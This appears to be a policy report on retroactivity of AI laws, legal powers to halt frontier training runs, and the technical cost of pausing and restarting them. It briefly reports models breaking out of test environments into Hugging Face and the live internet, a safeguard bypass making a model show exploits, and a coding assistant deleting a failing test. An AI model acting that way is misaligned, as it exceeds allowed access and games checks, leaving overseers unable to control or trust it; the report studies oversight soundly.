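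Under *Landgraf*, a court first looks for a clear statement by Congress about which events the statute covers. If there is none, the court considers whether the statute "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", for example, by taking away rights that people had when they acted or by increasing their liability for past conduct. If it does, the court applies the statute only to later events.

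A law is not retroactive just because it upsets someone's plans. The Court gave the example of a ban on gambling, which applies only to future conduct even though it harms a person who has already begun to build a casino. A developer on day 45 is in much the same position. The presumption against retroactivity does not protect the casino owner, though other protections may apply, such as a vested right to finish the building.

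*Landgraf* sets a rule for reading federal statutes, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws. California and New York have similar presumptions. California's Supreme Court applied the state's presumption in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), when it refused to apply a new liability rule to claims that had arisen earlier. New York's highest court used the *Landgraf* test in *Regina Metropolitan* (2020) to keep new rules on rent overcharges from applying to past conduct.

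Whether a new law applies to a training run already in progress depends on which event the law regulates, so the statute's verb can matter more than its effective date. If the statute regulates "beginning to train", that event was over on day 1 and the statute does not apply to the example run. If it regulates "training", the developer does more of the regulated activity every day, and the law can apply from day 45.

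Most duties clearly concern either future or past conduct. A requirement to secure the weights from day 45, or to test the model before release, covers what the developer has yet to do. Fining a developer for starting a run without a risk assessment, when no law required one at the time, would punish a completed act. A court would refuse to impose that fine unless the legislature had clearly instructed it to. If the penalty were criminal, the US Constitution would forbid it outright.

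Data already used in training raises harder questions. A duty to describe all the training data at release depends partly on earlier facts, but American courts have long accepted that this alone does not make a law retroactive. An order to delete the weights because of data the developer had used lawfully before day 45 would be much more doubtful. The developer would argue that the order penalised finished work. The government would reply that keeping and using the weights was a continuing activity, and a court could reasonably side with either.

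### Legal certainty in the EU and South Korea

EU law reaches similar results through the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable. In *Racke* (1979), the Court of Justice held that a measure generally cannot take effect before its publication. The court allows exceptions where the purpose of the measure requires it and the legislature respects people's legitimate expectations. However, a new rule normally applies at once to the future effects of a situation that arose under the old one. In *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), the court applied a new treaty rule to a fixed-term employment contract signed before the rule took effect, because the contract was still running. A training run still in progress when a new rule takes effect looks much like that contract.

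The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who relied on a specific assurance from the authorities. In *Sofrimport* (1990), a cargo of Chilean apples was already at sea when the Commission suspended imports. The importer could rely on an existing regulation that required the Commission to take account of goods in transit. Because the Commission had not done so, the court annulled the suspension for those goods. The AI Act contains no such requirement for models in training. A developer that started training in June 2025 would also struggle to claim surprise, because the EU had published the Act, with its dates, in July 2024.

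The Commission's guidelines could be more useful to such a developer. They do not bind companies, but published guidelines can limit the Commission's discretion, as the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005). If the Commission later tried to fine a developer for difficulties it had reported to the AI Office, as the guidelines advise, the developer could cite that ruling.

South Korea's Constitutional Court makes a similar distinction. It rejects laws that apply retroactively to completed facts, except in rare cases. It generally accepts laws that apply to facts still unfolding, after weighing the public interest against people's reliance on the old rule. An unfinished training run is in the second category.

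The table applies each law to the example run as if its duties began on day 45:

| Law | Event that matters | Effect on the example run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First release in the EU | No extra time; risk assessment from day 45, notice by day 59, full compliance at release |
| California, SB 53 | Start of training for company status; release for transparency reports | Framework from day 45 if revenue exceeds $500 million; report by release |
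| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Probably the same as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Compute used | Safety duties probably from day 45 |

The EU's rule is the clearest of the four, but the two-year relief in Article 111(3) covers only models released before a set date in 2025. If the EU adds a new training duty in 2028, a developer in the middle of a training run will have to rely on whatever transitional clause lawmakers write then, or on the general principles if they write none.

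## Who can order a run to stop?

As of December 2026, neither American nor EU law expressly lets an official stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. The existing powers mostly concern who may use a finished model, where its developer may sell it, or what data went into it. The US government forced two frontier models offline in June 2026, but its order covered access, not training. Most proposals since then also deal with models in use.

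Only an order against training itself forces a developer to stop a run. A developer can obey an order against using one model and keep training the next. If an agency bans a model on day 45 of its successor's run, the successor's training can continue at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. An order against release puts more pressure on the developer, which may now be training a model it cannot sell, but the developer still decides whether to stop.

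### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was generally available with safeguards, while Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a smaller group of customers. Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes' notice. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

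The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem minor and said other companies' models shared it. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models available.

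The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that access returned the next day. Customers had lost both models for more than two weeks because of an order whose text applied only to foreigners.

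Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the order restricted training. A run in progress that day could lawfully continue, although Anthropic had to keep its foreign staff away from both models, which could have slowed any team that used the models.

### Could export controls stop a training run?

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one so broadly, to cut off every foreign national in the world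 from a product already on sale.

The Act mainly controls the movement of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign people. It also covers giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The June order already stretched the idea, because someone who uses a model online receives its answers, not its weights. The department had earlier advised that letting foreign customers use software remotely is generally not an export of that software.

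The Act is even harder to apply to a domestic training run. If American staff train a model on an American cluster and the weights stay there, nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything. The department could still disrupt the run indirectly. It could require a licence before foreign engineers see the weights or code, and a developer with many such engineers might have to stop. It could also block the transfer of a checkpoint to a cluster abroad. The Act does cover some activities by Americans that involve no export, such as support for nuclear or biological weapons, but the department would need to connect the run to a weapons programme, and a general fear that the finished model might help a terrorist is a weak connection.

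The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 had the same limit. It would have required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Under the rule, the example developer could not have freely sent a checkpoint abroad after day 29 but could have finished the run at home.

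A president who ordered a run to stop without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. Export-control orders are harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from most ordinary court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. Anthropic would have had a reasonable statutory argument in June, and a developer ordered to stop a purely domestic run would have a stronger one.

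### Courts, data regulators and the power supply

A judge can stop a run as part of a lawsuit if the run probably breaks the law. For example, a copyright owner could ask for an injunction against training on pirated books. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lasts at most 14 days and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same period. A run is not illegal just because it is dangerous, which makes lawsuits difficult to use for anyone worried about safety.

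Data protection regulators have come closest to halting training. In July 2024, Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its models, and lifted the ban about two months later when Meta agreed to changes. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to the High Court over Grok, and the social network X agreed to suspend the use of some European users' posts for training. Both companies could still train on other data. Partway through a run, a developer can easily remove such posts from the data not yet used, but the model has already learned from the posts it was trained on.

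The main AI laws outside the EU give officials little power to stop a run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on civil penalties and don't authorize any official to halt one. South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach of the AI Basic Act, which might affect a run if the way the company was conducting it breached the Act.

Officials could not quickly get around these limits by cutting off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so at speed, and that a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup generators and batteries can also keep data centres running, as in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. The study is about models in use, which can run at many small sites. Training needs far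 more computing power, so a frontier run would be much easier to find, but finding it would not give officials the legal authority to cut its power.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
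- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

This power is worded as a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

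None of the three measures mentions training. The third is for a model that is already on the market or about to reach it. The second is less specific and could cover a pause in training, which would be a natural way to reduce a risk that grows as the run continues. But it is unclear whether Article 93 applies to an unreleased model.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act suggests that the Commission cannot order a run to stop before the model reaches the market, since it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission can reply that the Act requires notice of a large model before training ends, and that its guidelines require providers to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including pretraining. It can add that these duties would mean little if it could do nothing about a breach until release. This argument has some force, but a duty to assess risks during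 training does not imply a power to stop the training. A court would more likely read the exclusion as written, at least for a company's first model.

The Commission's position is stronger when a provider continues to train a model it has already released. The model is on the market, and under the guidelines the further training is part of the same lifecycle. A request to suspend that training until the provider fixes a serious risk would fit the second kind of measure quite well. For a new model, the Commission can warn that it will restrict the release. Most companies would take that seriously, but one that did not plan to sell in Europe could ignore it.

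The Act's procedural rights come from EU product law, which gives the provider at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. If the Commission raised its concerns on day 45 of the example run, it could normally act no earlier than day 59, by which time the run would have used another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In an emergency, the Commission can act without hearing from the provider first. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

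### From SB 1047 to the House bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with training more directly than most later bills. Developers would have needed a "full shutdown" capability before starting a run, covering both training and every copy of the model under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' runs.

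SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but it gave no official the right to use that capability. Each developer would have set out in its own safety protocol when it would shut its model down, and the attorney general could have sued if the developer broke the law. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

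The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. SB 1047 gave no official this kind of power, but the Act would apply mainly to models in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

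Under the bill, the Secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and "loss of control". A frightening test result would not be enough, although Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds as if the Secretary could act on a warning.

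The bill does not cover a half-finished run. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, which is impossible for a model still in training. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the breach that prompted it.

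The cost test would be easy to meet. The bill covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example cluster uses $4.8 million of computing a day and passes $100 million on day 21. The Department could also widen the definitions by rule, perhaps far enough to include unreleased models. Even then, the first power on the bill's list is to stop "inference", which means running a model to produce output. That would halt reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, but probably not pretraining. To stop pretraining, the Secretary would probably have to rely on the broader power to "shut down" the technology.

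An order would have no time limit. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the bill did cover the example run and the order came on day 45, the company would have its answer by day 52. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but if it waited until the last day, it would file on day 105, after the run should have ended. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day, about four times the cluster's assumed daily cost.

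The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress may be friendlier, because Democrats will control both chambers, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House.

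### Anthropic's draft and the later proposals

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The court order would last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

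Unlike the House bill, the draft would let a judge act before anyone was harmed. It is less clear whether the judge could stop training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the court's power as one over a model's release or use. But the draft would forbid the rest of the federal government to suspend a model's "development, deployment or internal use". If the court's power covers only release and use, nobody in the federal government could suspend a run under the bill. If it extends to development, a judge could halt the example run from day 45 to day 90, and training would end around day 145.

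Safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. The June order supports this view, because the Commerce Department acted alone and within hours, but that also helps explain why Anthropic would want a judge involved. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws. Nobody has introduced the draft in Congress.

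A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. Its sponsors introduced it in July and published a summary of proposed changes on 19 November, but no new bill text. The same day, three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

California's recommendations of 18 November cover more of the training process. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, they include independent testing at every stage of training, an emergency power to order an immediate shutdown, and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Testing throughout training would give the state evidence about an unfinished model, and a cap on self-improvement could hardly work without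 some control over runs. The governor-elect has said he will work on the recommendations with the legislature, starting in January.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes federal legislation that would give the government an explicit power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He sets out five principles for the legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

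These ideas are at an early stage. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company was still working out whether its pacing ideas could become legislation (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei's essay offers only an "early outline". In it, Amodei also supports letting states go beyond federal law in most areas, so a developer could one day face halt orders from both Washington and California. Mowshowitz (2026) approves of this support for state authority in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

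| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What it could stop | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Systems on offer to customers | No limit | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use; training unclear | 45 days | A judge rules before the halt |
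| California's recommendations | An "emergency" | State of California | Not limited to one stage | No bill text yet | No bill text yet |
| Amodei's principles | Risky training | Federal government | Training | No bill text yet | No bill text yet |

### Speed, error and political misuse

The case for a power to stop runs quickly is strongest when a model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face breach showed that this can happen. During reinforcement learning and testing, a model may have tools, accounts and internet access, and a two-week wait for a hearing could be far too long. During pretraining, the model mostly predicts text and takes no actions. Unless somebody is about to steal the weights, a judge can usually hear both sides while the run continues.

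The most common objection is that the triggers are vague. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would use such a power, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. California's "emergency" trigger is an obvious example. The House bill is also vague, even though it gives figures for deaths and damage, because it defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to finish its task, a common fault that doesn't justify shutting down a model.

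Officials can also make mistakes or misuse the power. If Anthropic was right that the weakness in Fable 5 was minor and widespread, the June order took two models away from Anthropic's customers for little gain in safety. Outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified, because the government kept its reasons secret. Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. There is no public proof of that motive. A duty to publish reasons, with technical details removed where necessary, would have made the suspicion easier to test.

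American courts balance speed against fairness using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A judge weighs what the company stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in acting. The government must normally hold a hearing before it acts, but in an emergency it can hold one afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine at once if it posed an immediate danger. The law set fairly specific standards, and the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing after the order.

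The House bill meets part of that standard. It requires a quick answer, within five days, but the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether to keep it, and the loss-of-control trigger is much looser than the mining law's. Anthropic's draft gives the company an independent judge but could be too slow for a model that is already causing harm. A sensible compromise would let an agency stop a run immediately, but the order would expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

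### What a halt order would have to say about a half-finished run

A developer ordered to halt a run on day 45 would need to know what it could still do. None of the proposals with draft text was written mainly for that situation. The House bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records as evidence. It does not mention the training state, which is also stored in a checkpoint and which the developer would need to resume the run cleanly. The bill also sets no conditions for resuming.

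An order against one run might also achieve little if the developer could move the 100,000 chips to another, either by starting a similar model the next day or by copying the checkpoint and calling the continuation a new project. If a developer finishes a much stronger model while another run is on day 45, a legislature adopting Amodei's waiting period would also have to decide whether the finished model may help with the rest of that run or only with later ones.

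Testing is perhaps the most important omission. The developer and outside evaluators have to run the model to find out whether it is dangerous, and an order that suspends all "internal use" could prohibit those tests. The halt might then last until its deadline without producing any new evidence for the judge or official to consider.

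## What does it take to stop a run and restart it?

During pretraining, engineers can stop the example run, save its state and restart it later, losing less than an hour of computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs under $200,000, compared with $480 million for the whole run. Almost all the cost of a pause comes from the wait between stopping and restarting. Reinforcement learning is harder to resume because the tasks, tools and graders may change during the pause. In either stage, stopping leaves a saved model that somebody can still use, test, steal or train further.

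### An orderly stop, step by step

Developers already stop runs on purpose. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large training jobs start up, lists common reasons, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint after the model's error suddenly jumps, or freeing chips for a more urgent job. A developer that receives a halt order can use much the same procedure.

A cluster trains a model in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's weights once. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step takes about 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of that size. The engineers let the current step finish before stopping, so that every chip holds the same version of the model.

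They then save a checkpoint. To continue the run exactly, they need:

- the weights
- the optimiser state, which is a running record of recent adjustments, typically two numbers for each weight
- the step number and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment
- the state of the random number generators
- the position in the training data

The full checkpoint needed to restart a run is much larger than the model's weights alone. In common number formats, a weight takes 2 bytes and its full training state takes about 14. For the one-trillion-parameter version of the example run, the weights take up 2 terabytes and the full checkpoint takes up 14.

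The position in the data matters because Meta's engineers do not allow a run to skip a batch or train on it twice. If a developer restores only the weights, training can continue, but the tutorial *Pre-train and observe* treats the result as a new run segment. A regulator might take the same view, so a developer that wants an old rule to keep covering a resumed run should save the full state.

Next, the engineers release the chips or keep them reserved. Shutting down a large job can change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The example cluster has about six times as many chips as the 16,000 Meta used, so its operator would probably want to warn the power company or shut down in stages.

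To restart a run, the engineers get the chips back, load the checkpoint and reconnect the chips to each other. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step then takes several minutes because the software has to set itself up again. The whole restart takes up to 10 minutes. The engineers then compare the step number, learning rate and error with the records from before the stop. An unexplained jump suggests that they failed to restore something or that a chip is faulty.

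### What an abrupt stop loses

If the power fails or the developer has to stop at once, the run restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Meta's engineers save the model every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. At that interval, the example run would lose at most 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and half that on average. The maximum loss is 0.02% of the run's total and would cost about $111,000.

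Developers who save a run less often lose more progress when it stops. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes an early run that lost a lot of progress because it was saved infrequently. For a later 123-billion-parameter model, the developers saved more often and added a feature that saves current work before a job ends. Newer systems can save so often that little work has to be repeated after a restart. *TierCheck* (2026) reports recovery times in seconds for a model with 40 billion parameters.

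The loss is too small to justify delaying an urgent halt. If a model in training is attacking somebody's computers, the regulator should not let it continue for another half hour to save $111,000 of work. In less urgent cases, a developer given an hour's notice loses almost nothing.

### How often large runs stop anyway

Large runs can continue despite frequent interruptions. Pretraining of Llama 3's largest model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

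Newer figures from Meta cover larger clusters:

| Cluster | Interruptions per day | Useful training time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,000 chips | About 9 | Over 90% |
| Later run, 32,000 chips | About 9 | 95–97% |
| 100,000 chips, all restarting after a fault | About 80 | 44% |
| 100,000 chips, only the affected group restarting | About 80 | 80% |

The figure for 32,000 chips assumes eight chips per server. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster then takes 10 minutes to restart, only 8 of every 18 minutes go to training. They instead divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that the others can continue while one restarts. A run that needs 100 days of useful training would take 227 days if the whole cluster restarted after each failure, and 125 days if only the affected group did.

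*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure, over 3,000 interruptions a week for 100,000 chips, but it seems to count each chip as a separate machine. With eight chips per machine, its failure rate gives about 375 interruptions a week, or one every 27 minutes, which is fairly close to Meta's estimate.

These records make it hard to argue that a halt order would ruin a pretraining run. The order stops the run once, while hardware faults may stop it dozens of times a day. But most of the recorded interruptions lasted minutes. After a halt of several months, the developer may have replaced some of the chips, updated the software or lost the engineers who knew the run best.

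### Why reinforcement learning is harder to resume

In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish a batch of attempts before the training algorithm can score them and update the weights. A step can take minutes or hours, according to Chen and colleagues, and restarting the whole job discards the unfinished attempts. An abrupt stop near the end of a two-hour step on the example cluster would waste about $400,000. Chen and colleagues recommend saving a checkpoint after every step, which delays training by only about five seconds.

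A checkpoint of the model does not preserve an unfinished attempt at a task. A model learning to program may have edited files, installed software and started other programs during the attempt. If the engineers restore the conversation but not those files, the model may try to use something that no longer exists. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation, files and running programs together, between two of the model's actions. The system does not cover changes outside the sealed environment, such as an entry in a remote database.

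Interruptions can also spoil the training data. In one test, Zhou and colleagues deliberately caused a memory error while a model was fixing a bug. The model treated the error as part of the task, tried to solve a memory problem and never found the real bug. In another test, they injected faults with a probability of 0.5% at each step, which affected about 9% of attempts because each attempt had many steps.

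The simplest way to avoid this is either to let the current attempts finish or to discard them. The median attempt in the same study lasted nearly eight minutes, which is too long for an emergency stop. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for stopping research jobs, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision. Reaching that decision can take much longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI model ran for two and a half hours after an alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

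A long pause can change how a run is graded, however good its checkpoints are. Some developers use other AI models as graders, and another company may control those models. *Agent World Model* (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judges of a model's attempts. The company hosting a model can change it without the developer's consent, and *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) gives this as a reason why others may not reproduce its results exactly. If the grader changes during a pause, the same attempt may get a different score, and the resumed run will train the model towards a slightly different goal. The developer can reduce this risk by using graders it controls and keeping fixed versions of the tools.

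Fixed versions of tools do not help when the tools were the reason for the pause. OpenAI kept some jobs paused while it moved them to more secure environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the later resumption of frontier training in offline environments. A model that had learned to search the live web would have to continue training with an offline substitute.

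It is unclear how much such changes affect the finished model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of a small model and found that their average scores differed by only about 1.6 to 2 points. Small differences between runs may matter little. But the three runs used the same environment, so we can't infer from this result what happens when the tools or graders change halfway through.

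### What a pause of the example run costs

If the example cluster stands idle for 12 days at $4.8 million a day, the developer loses $57.6 million, or 12% of the run's total cost. Switching the chips off saves little, because most of the $4.8 million pays for the chips and buildings, whether or not anyone uses them. If the cluster draws 140 megawatts and electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, the full electricity bill is about $235,000 a day.

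The loss is smaller if the developer uses the chips for other work. Suppose it uses 80% of them for work worth 75% as much as the run. It then recovers 60% of the chips' value, so the 12-day pause costs $23 million. A large developer usually has other work available, since the final runs of released models used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. During its first pause in 2026, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). An order to halt all training would leave less other work for the chips.

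The cost can rise if the developer has rented the cluster for exactly 100 days, because it must then find another 12 days of computing, perhaps at a higher price. Some staff may have nothing useful to do while the run is stopped. A later release also delays sales. Some of that income may only arrive later, but the developer loses it permanently if customers go elsewhere or if the next model still replaces this one as originally scheduled.

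| Item | Assumption | Cost over 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, restarting and checking | One hour of the whole cluster | $0.2 million |
| Chips, if idle | $2 per chip-hour | $57.6 million |
| Chips, if doing other work | 80% busy, on work worth 75% as much | $23 million |
| More expensive computing at the end | $1 extra per chip-hour for 12 days | $28.8 million |
| Staff with nothing to do | 300 people at $2,000 a day | $7.2 million |
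| Lost profit | $5 million a day | $60 million |

The pause costs about $154 million if the chips sit idle and every other item is included, and about $23 million if the chips do other work and there are no further losses. The assumptions about staff, rent and profit are illustrative, but they show why two honest estimates of the same pause could differ nearly sevenfold.

The technical cost of stopping and restarting is the $0.2 million in the first row. The competitive cost is mostly in the last row, and it depends on what rivals do. If one developer stops for 12 days, its rivals can use the time to win customers and catch up. If all of them stop, they still lose money on idle chips and delayed sales, but none gains on the others. Some of one company's lost profit goes to competitors whose customers are just as well served, so a regulator should not count all of it as a loss to society.

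A long pause can make a run obsolete. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, a new run started about 199 days after the example run began could match it with 55% of the compute. A developer that stopped the example run on day 45 would still have 55% of it left to do, so after a pause of about five months, starting over would take no more compute than finishing. This assumes that the developer cannot apply the better methods to the old checkpoint. In practice it could probably use some of them, so the break-even point would come later.

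### What happens to the saved model

The day-45 checkpoint is already a model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than either the EU or the Californian threshold. Meta finished pretraining Llama 3 by lowering the learning rate to zero and averaging several checkpoints, then began post-training from the result. The developer of the example run could do much the same with its half-trained model. The result would be weaker than planned, but quite possibly good enough to sell. An order that stopped only pretraining would not prevent this.

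*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restricting training, post-training and inference, which means running a model. It argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments need to focus on inference. This also applies to a dangerous checkpoint, because running it takes far less computing than training it. Limits on training compute, such as those that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes, would stop the run from growing but would not be enough to stop people from using a saved checkpoint. That paper also proposes restrictions on deployment.

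The checkpoint also needs protection from theft for as long as it exists. A thief who only wants to run or fine-tune the model needs just the 2 terabytes of weights, which would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a model is very hard once its weights have leaked. A developer that moves its security staff to other projects during a pause could make the model more dangerous than it was during training.

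Deleting the checkpoint would remove that risk, provided the developer found every copy. But it would destroy $216 million of computing and the best evidence of what the model could do. Deletion makes sense if the authorities have decided that the run must never resume and if nobody needs the model for an investigation. Until those questions are settled, the developer should keep the full checkpoint in secure storage.

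The developer may also have to stop routinely deleting old checkpoints. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers of a 512-chip reinforcement learning run save a checkpoint every 5 to 10 minutes and keep only the last three. Those would cover half an hour at most, so investigators could not go back further to find out when a dangerous ability appeared.

A halt order should therefore set rules for the checkpoint as well as the run. These would be reasonable defaults while the authorities decide whether training may resume:

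| Activity | Default during the halt |
|---|---|
| Storing the full checkpoint | Required, with strong security and no automatic deletion |
| Testing the model | Allowed in an isolated environment |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Forbidden, except where a test needs it |
| Using the model's output to train another model | Forbidden |
| Using the model for the company's own work | Forbidden if the model itself may be dangerous |
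| Copying the checkpoint to another site | Only with the authority's approval |

The exception for fine-tuning is necessary because a half-trained model may not follow instructions well enough for evaluators to test what it can do. They may need to train it a little first, and they should delete the modified copy after testing unless it is needed as evidence. If the halt is about something other than the model, such as a dispute over the developer's paperwork, the authority could allow internal use and most fine-tuning.

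## What happened when developers paused training in 2026?

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, for about two weeks in the summer and 12 days in the autumn, and Anthropic postponed a run it had planned to start in November. OpenAI resumed training both times, which is good evidence that a developer can halt large-scale training and continue it later. The pauses are weaker evidence about safety, because no government ordered them and each company decided for itself what to stop, what to fix and when to go on.

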